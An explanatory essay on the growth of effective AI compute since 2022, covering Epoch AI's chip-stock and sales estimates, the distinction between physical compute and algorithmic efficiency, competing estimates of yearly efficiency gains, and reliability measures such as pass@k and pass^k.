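# The growth of effective AI compute in the 2020s and whether scale makes AI systems reliable

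## What effective compute and reliability mean

Effective compute measures the computing available to artificial intelligence (AI), including both the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them. It rises when companies install more hardware or when researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. By one common estimate, it grew about ten-thousand-fold in the four years after 2022. Has AI become more reliable as effective compute has grown?

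The 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that AI remained unreliable while effective compute grew roughly 10,000-fold, and that there is therefore little reason to expect it to automate white-collar work soon. A more hopeful observer can point to how much more AI systems learned to do over the same years. The disagreement arises partly because "compute" and "reliable" are each used in several senses. "Compute" can refer to every AI chip in the world, the chips sold last quarter or the training of a single model, and "reliable" can mean anything from "usually right" to "right every time".

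### Operations and chips

The basic unit of AI computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine performs it.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Leading examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Because these chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch AI converts counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), or multiples of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022.

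Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse format that chips handle quickly. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Older chips count for less than one H100e each. For example, a sample record in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists about 147,600 Nvidia A100s sold in the first quarter of 2022, which count as about 46,600 H100e.

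These are specifications on paper, and a chip's performance in use can differ. Estimates of growth can also vary widely with the measure chosen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) had grown 4.6 times.

### Stock, sales and a single training run

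The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in service at a given time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a cumulative capacity of more than 15 million H100e. That figure adds up deliveries over several years, and it may include some of the newest chips that had not yet been installed.

Sales in a period are a flow into that stock. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months, referring to the chips sold each quarter. This is easy to mistake for the growth rate of the stock, which can be quite different. If the stock is 10 million H100e and sales stay flat at 2 million a quarter, sales growth is zero, but the stock grows by 80% in a year, to 18 million.

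Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Training compute measures an amount of arithmetic, whereas stock and sales figures measure the speed of machines. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At its full 8-bit rate, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to do that much arithmetic, 100,000 of them would need about a month, and a stock of 15 million H100e would need under five hours. Real runs need more time or more chips because hardware seldom reaches its rated speed.

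No developer can use the whole stock, because many companies own pieces of it and much of it does other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides the compute that leading developers use among research, training and inference, and distinguishes it from the compute they own. A tenfold larger stock therefore does not imply tenfold larger training runs. The added compute might instead go to running more experiments or serving more customers.

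Inference compute is the computing used to run a finished model. It once attracted less attention than training, but developers have found that a model often does better when it can work for longer on a single question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference-time scaling, in which the model uses more computing power to generate intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. A claim that "more compute" improves a system may therefore refer to training or to inference.

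### From physical to effective compute

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has twice as many chips and runs them for the same length of time, which gives it 200 units. Its researchers have also found algorithms that get the same result with a third of the compute. The company can now train a model that would have taken 600 units with last year's methods. Its physical compute has doubled, its compute efficiency has tripled, and its effective compute has risen sixfold.

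Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on AI software, gives the general rule that effective compute equals training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, each training method has its own curve. Using more compute moves a developer up the curve. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, so that reaching any level of capability takes less compute. Effective compute expresses that shift as the amount of extra hardware that would have produced the same improvement with the old method.

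Epoch AI counts improvements in training data, as well as in algorithms, as part of a "better method", so it considers the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. The picture also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as it moves, so that one factor describes the saving at every scale. Epoch AI calls this oversimplified. An improvement might save little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one, and then the efficiency gain depends on where on the graph one measures it.

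The same multiplication works for a whole fleet of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines better hardware, larger investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms into a single growth rate, because it treats a fleet running improved algorithms as comparable to a larger fleet without them. Epoch AI uses the term more narrowly, for the training of one model. A figure for the growth of effective compute needs to come with the definition used and a starting year, because efficiency gains are measured relative to the methods of an earlier date.

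Effective compute does not measure reliability. To find the efficiency gain, researchers hold capability fixed, usually as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and see how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. An older and a newer model that both average 70% count as equals, even if the older one fails on the same few kinds of task every time and the newer one fails unpredictably on all of them. A large rise in effective compute could therefore accompany a large rise in reliability, or none.

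### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do. Researchers usually report it as average accuracy on a benchmark, or as the hardest task the system can complete. Reliability is how dependably the system does what it can do. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety when the system fails, and treats all four as separate from raw capability. A pocket calculator, for example, can do very little, but people trust it completely within that range.

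Consistency is the easiest part of reliability to quantify, and the standard measures start from repeated attempts at the same task. The simplest, pass@1 ("pass at one"), is the chance of success on one attempt, which most benchmarks report as accuracy.

When a model gets more than one attempt, its results depend on what counts as success. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a code-writing model called Codex using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues. It suits programming because automatic tests can pick out a working program among the failures. Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of the k samples.

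A customer asking for a refund has no such oracle and gets one attempt, as does the next customer. For work of this kind Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
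- pass^k = pᵏ

If p is 80%, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so pass@4 is about 99.8%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, so pass^4 is about 41%. At k = 1, both measures equal p.

Researchers compute these figures for each task in a benchmark and then average them. The order matters because success rates differ so much between tasks. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solved on a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is about 36%, which gives under 2% when raised to the fourth power. The correct pass^4 for the three problems is about 22%, nearly all of it from the first problem. Readers therefore can't calculate pass^k from a published accuracy score alone.

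Nobody knows p exactly, so Yao and colleagues estimate the measures from the number of successes c in n runs of a task. Their estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose a system succeeds in eight runs out of ten. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but that method gives too high an estimate on average. With only ten runs of a single task, either estimate is rough.

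Two agents can both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks in different ways. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, while Agent B solves every task 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two types of agent. They distinguish them by measuring outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

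| Measure | Agent A: always solves the same 80 tasks | Agent B: solves each task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Which agent is better depends on the work. A user of Agent A can learn which tasks not to give it and stop checking its work on the rest. Agent B's work always needs checking, but where checking is easy, a few retries will get almost everything done.

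The last two rows also measure different things. An agent that failed every task every time would score a perfect 1 for outcome consistency and zero on pass^4. Pass^k depends on capability as well as consistency, so if Agent B improved to 95% on every task, its pass^4 would rise to about 81%. Outcome consistency can fall as a system improves. If an agent goes from solving each task 10% of the time to solving it half the time, its score drops from 0.64 to 0. To judge whether reliability has grown, one must first decide whether it means how often repeated attempts all succeed or how predictable the outcome is for a system of given ability.

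### Scale alone

"Scale alone" means more compute with the method, the tools, and the kind and quality of the data held fixed. On the graph of compute against capability, it is movement along one curve. A larger training run may use more text of the same kind and quality. For a finished model, scale alone means more inference compute with nothing else changed. A calculator would make a model's arithmetic more dependable, but that improvement would come from the tool.

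Effective compute can therefore grow faster than scale. A developer can increase it sixfold by using six times as many chips, or by using twice as many chips with algorithms that are three times as efficient. Only the first increase comes from scale alone. If a system built the second way is more reliable, the extra chips may have contributed little to the improvement. Isolating the effect of scale is even harder when comparing a model from 2022 with one from 2026, because the chips, algorithms, data and tools have all changed.

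## Counting the chips: estimates of the physical compute stock

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips in the world from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage, because nobody publishes a count. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sold, and Google and Amazon make chips largely for their own data centres.

### From revenue to a total

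Epoch AI divides Nvidia's AI revenue among the chip models on sale, then uses each model's price to estimate how many the company sold. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 includes about 541,000 B300s, then Nvidia's newest chip, worth about $23 billion at $43,000 each. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, for a total of about 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

The evidence is weaker for other makers. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, which produces them, and from estimated production costs. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns against taking the ranges for Huawei's chips "too literally". Its entries for Amazon are single estimates without ranges.

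The total is the sum of the estimates for every chip model and quarter. It can be more certain, in percentage terms, than the individual estimates, because an overestimate for one chip may offset an underestimate for another. But errors in the same direction do not cancel out. For example, if Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips are all too low, it will overestimate the number of all those chips, which affects the total substantially because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the compute.

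Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips from its estimates. It considers the effect negligible because the stock grows much faster than it wears out, and its sales records support this. The table adds up those sales by year, leaving out chips sold before 2022 and using Epoch AI's later estimate for the total at the end of 2025.

| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Total sold by year's end (million H100e) |
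|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |

Even if owners had scrapped every chip they bought in 2022 and 2023, the total at the end of 2025 would have been only about 8% lower.

The delay between sale and use matters more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but many of the newest chips were still in transit or awaiting installation. About 16 million H100e were running at that point if chips take one quarter to enter service, or about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. The full delay may be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for instance when it sells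 to a server manufacturer.

The total of 20 million replaced an estimate of 15 million that Epoch AI had announced only a few months earlier, on 8 January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that announcement, along with an estimate that the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Most of the difference between the two totals is due to timing, since Epoch AI's January records for Nvidia ran only to late October 2025.

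*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Li, found that the 8-bit capacity of all the chips sold to date had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's records add up to about 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total by mid-2026 would be roughly 33 million. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025 and assuming that quarterly sales grew at their recent rate gives about 34 million. The number in service was probably several million lower than these totals for chips sold.

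### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. For all the major chip designers, it estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. More recently, its *Trends in AI* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5 times a year since 2024.

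The first two estimates differ mainly in the period they cover. An average that starts in 2019 includes several years before the surge that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Including other chipmakers makes less difference. In Epoch AI's records, Nvidia's sales alone grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

The rate of 3.3 is an average over a period of uneven growth. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in volume, and have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

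Epoch AI describes the rate of 3.3 as growth in total computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. If sales have grown at the same rate for a long time, the total grows at that rate too, but when sales growth slows, growth in the total takes time to slow. After the boom of 2023, each quarter's sales were very large compared with everything sold earlier, so the stock still roughly tripled in 2025 even though sales were by then growing more slowly. The figure of 2.6 for the year to mid-2026 suggests that the two rates are now nearly equal.

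The data could overstate growth because the records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes these companies seem to enter the market all at once. Epoch AI says that they made up less than 10% of production in the first quarter of 2024 and that the effect on the trend is probably minimal. In its own records for that quarter, however, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold, with more than half of that share from Amazon. The effect on the trend is still probably minimal, because Nvidia's sales data have no such gap and show growth close to the overall rate.

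Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large ones. Over four years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the total about 120-fold, and growth of 2.5 times a year about 40-fold. Both are far short of ten-thousand-fold, so something other than the world's supply of chips, such as better algorithms, must account for a large part of that figure.

### More chips, faster chips and more money

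Sales of computing power can rise because companies buy more chips or because each chip is faster. Nvidia's records cover the whole period, so they can be used to roughly separate the two effects. In the third quarter of 2022 the company sold about 221,000 AI chips, nearly all of them A100s, with an average speed of 0.33 H100e. Three years later it sold about 1.03 million, mostly B200s and B300s, with an average speed of 2.3 H100e. The number of chips rose 4.7 times and the average speed 6.9 times, so the total computing power sold rose 32-fold. This is equivalent to annual growth of about 1.7 times in the number of chips and 1.9 times in their average speed.

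The relative contributions of chip numbers and performance per chip can be quite different over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100e in one quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPU models.

Performance per dollar is a different way to divide the same growth, rather than a third factor to multiply by the first two. A buyer's computing power equals the number of chips times the speed of each, but it also equals the money spent times the performance that each dollar buys. Epoch AI calculates the second of these for each quarter's sales:

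performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units of chip *i* sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units of chip *i* sold)

The sums cover 24 chip models, so a widely sold chip has more influence than a rare one. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. It also adjusts prices for inflation.

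By this measure, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. New chips cost more, but their performance has risen faster than their price. An Nvidia GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance.

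Most of the growth in computing power between early 2023 and late 2025 came from bigger budgets. The chips in Epoch AI's data cost buyers about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending thus rose about sixteenfold, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year. Combined with a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, this would multiply computing power by 2.5 each year, the same as the recent trend in chip sales. The match is partly coincidence, since capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment.

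The level of performance per dollar is less certain than its trend. Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include Nvidia's high profit margin, but figures closer to cost for the chips that Google and Amazon procure for themselves. This makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. The prices also exclude the server around the chip or module.

### What peak speed leaves out

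Counting in H100e compares chips in a single number format, so it can hide real differences between them. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100e because their 8-bit speeds are the same. But on the measure that allows for different formats, the GB300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, its older counterpart, because the newer chip is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. This format is less precise than 8-bit but precise enough for much of the work of running a model.

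Memory can limit a chip's output more than arithmetic speed does. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion eight-bit weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, which an H100 could do in 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading those 70 billion bytes from its memory takes about 21 milliseconds, some 300 times as long, so a chip serving one user would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. A chip with the same peak speed and more memory can therefore serve more users at once. Epoch AI's sales data nevertheless combine the H100 with the H200, which has much more memory, and count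 each as one H100e.

Chips also have to exchange data, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, cites tests of Nvidia's B200 running the model DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens per second in a standard eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that linked 72 chips with fast connections. Each B200 counts as the same number of H100e in both setups.

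Software can have an even larger effect. In the same article, an AMD chip's speed on one model rose from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second between February and May 2026, after programmers made three changes to a free program for running models. Even well-tuned workloads commonly reach only about 35–50% of a chip's peak speed, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for a job or a repair.

Agents make these differences larger. An agent may take many steps, and at each one it needs the record of everything it has read and done so far. Chips keep intermediate results for this record in memory to avoid processing it again. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, explains that long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory, which forces operators to move the stored results to slower memory or to other chips. The speed of those transfers limits how many agents the system can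 run.

To account for this, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Applying the index to the sales data gave the 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity to run agents. Since 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, capacity per unit of compute rose by nearly 80%, largely because newer chips made up more of the total.

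The 4.6 growth figure applies only to inference, since training makes different demands on hardware. It also covers a single year, during a change of chip generation, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. But it is more relevant than growth in H100e counts for anyone who hopes to make AI more dependable by letting it reason for longer or try a task several times. The hardware capacity available for that purpose has been growing faster than the H100e count.

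### Who holds the compute

The companies that build the best-known models use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
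| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians total about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the compute in service if chips take one quarter to install and about half if they take two. OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta reflect uncertainty about how their parent companies divide their chips.

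OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud providers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but about half of its capacity went to its cloud business, and part of the rest ran services such as recommendations. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Users of the rest of the world's stock probably include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models, and groups working on images, biology and robotics. OpenAI's total excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and including them might raise the total by about 25%.

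The stock is much more concentrated by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100e. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that capacity, according to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

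A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as its share keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while cumulative chip sales grew about 13-fold. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and development, so only part of the increase went towards better models.

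This kind of growth has a limit. In Epoch AI's example, two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's stock, so they could keep quadrupling it only if chip production sped up. Epoch AI doubts production could speed up enough without dramatically faster economic growth, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

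## Measuring how much better algorithms stretch compute

No company publishes a measure of how good its algorithms are, so researchers infer the compute efficiency gain from model performance. If a model performs better than its training compute would have predicted a few years earlier, they credit the difference to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as growth in output that extra inputs cannot account for. The difference also includes any errors in the data and in the assumed curve relating compute to performance. Across the estimates that Epoch AI collected in February 2026, the error bars span gains of 1.1 to 300 times a year.

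### From a curve to a yearly rate

Researchers first fit capability against training compute for models built with the same method, then see how far the curve shifts from year to year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the relation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. A model therefore needs F = exp((C − b)/k) to reach a given score. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of

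annual efficiency gain = exp(Δb/k)

They estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297. With that k, ten times the compute raises the score by about 0.39. A year of better methods raised it by about 0.30 with no extra compute. Getting the same 0.30 from compute alone would take about six times as much compute (exp(0.297/0.168)), so efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

The capability score combines 38 benchmarks, because the best models usually get nearly everything right on any single benchmark within a year or two. The paper assumes that a model's score on each benchmark is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the curves together puts 179 models on one scale, even if some were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

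The weak point of this estimate is k, which measures how much compute raises capability. Estimating k requires a family of models that share algorithms and data but differ in size, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough public data. Llama and Llama 2 gave efficiency gains of about five and four times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave about 20. Its k was lower, so more of the improvement over time had to come from better methods. Including each family's statistical uncertainty, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

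### The threefold estimate

The figure that forecasters have used most often, about threefold a year, comes from an older study. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. Their starting point was a known scaling law:

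L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training data, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The study treated better methods as though they increased N and D by a constant percentage each year, and found the percentages that best fitted the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). A later calculation with updated data widened the yearly range to between 1.5 and 64.

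The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that methods differ between developers, who decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, the fit will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate progress over time, and the errors reverse if they tend to use more. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, but the study's fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and the true gain might be only about 1.1 times a year. Whitfill presents this as a first estimate, since the experiments and the study differ in many other ways. Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 study and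 the benchmark paper, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter for Epoch AI.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability available for a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of the model that got there first.

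The analysis uses a dozen levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and doesn't fit a scaling law. For each level, it finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, then draws a line through those models. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction a year in the compute needed to reach a given level, and a weighted average of the slopes gives about 60-fold. The overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

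One critic objected that the result depended on a few large, inefficient models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. If a developer uses an enormous amount of compute to reach a capability level, the next model to reach it can look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 set the starting point for one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less compute, although methods had hardly advanced in that time. When the analyst removed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result.

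The instability goes beyond those two models. The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The same problem appeared earlier in image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months (about threefold a year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000-fold a year).

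Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. At the frontier, this was small compared with the growth in training compute, which was nearly 5,000-fold in their data and explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. Methods mattered much more at lower scores. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

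Mertens and colleagues also found that a single company could train two models that differed more than 40-fold in efficiency. A catch-up trend follows the most efficient model at each date, so it can reflect unusual models and errors in compute estimates as well as general progress.

| Estimate | Measure of capability | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
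| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | 38 benchmarks combined | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI, catch-up | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |

The estimates all show fast progress, and one based on the length of tasks that models can complete also comes out at about threefold a year. But most of them rely on the same few sources of compute data, and several have authors in common, so they are not independent. Ho's best guess in early 2026 was tenfold a year, including improvements in the later stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

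### Testing the inventions themselves

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total gain found by Ho and colleagues (2024) at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the inventions that could have produced it. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced modern components with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

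Most of the changes saved little compute. A better way of tracking word order improved efficiency by 44%, and moving the step that rescales the model's internal signals improved it by 87%. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the long short-term memory network (LSTM) to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work badly in an otherwise modern system, so that removing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale.

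They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened with compute. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, the Transformer's loss scaled as compute^−0.093 and the LSTM's as compute^−0.067. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to F^(0.093/0.067), or about F^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute F. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, which grows as F^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the Transformer.

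By contrast, a Transformer with four components reverted to earlier versions had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The later improvements therefore saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Guidelines published in 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, called for using most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, the researchers behind the Chinchilla model found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the old rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more as runs grew.

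At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these gains:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. The first two changes (352-fold and 3.7-fold) account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, the natural way to divide up a product. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

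These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which the paper estimates the gains. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals ranging from 485-fold to about 35,900-fold. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that some gains grow with scale than they are for any particular total. In the paper's sensitivity tests, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

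### Progress relative to what?

When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become 63% more efficient each year, even though the series introduces no new invention. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero.

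The zero assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two later studies that each found the gain growing with compute. One puts it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain does grow with compute, even more of the measured progress depends on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

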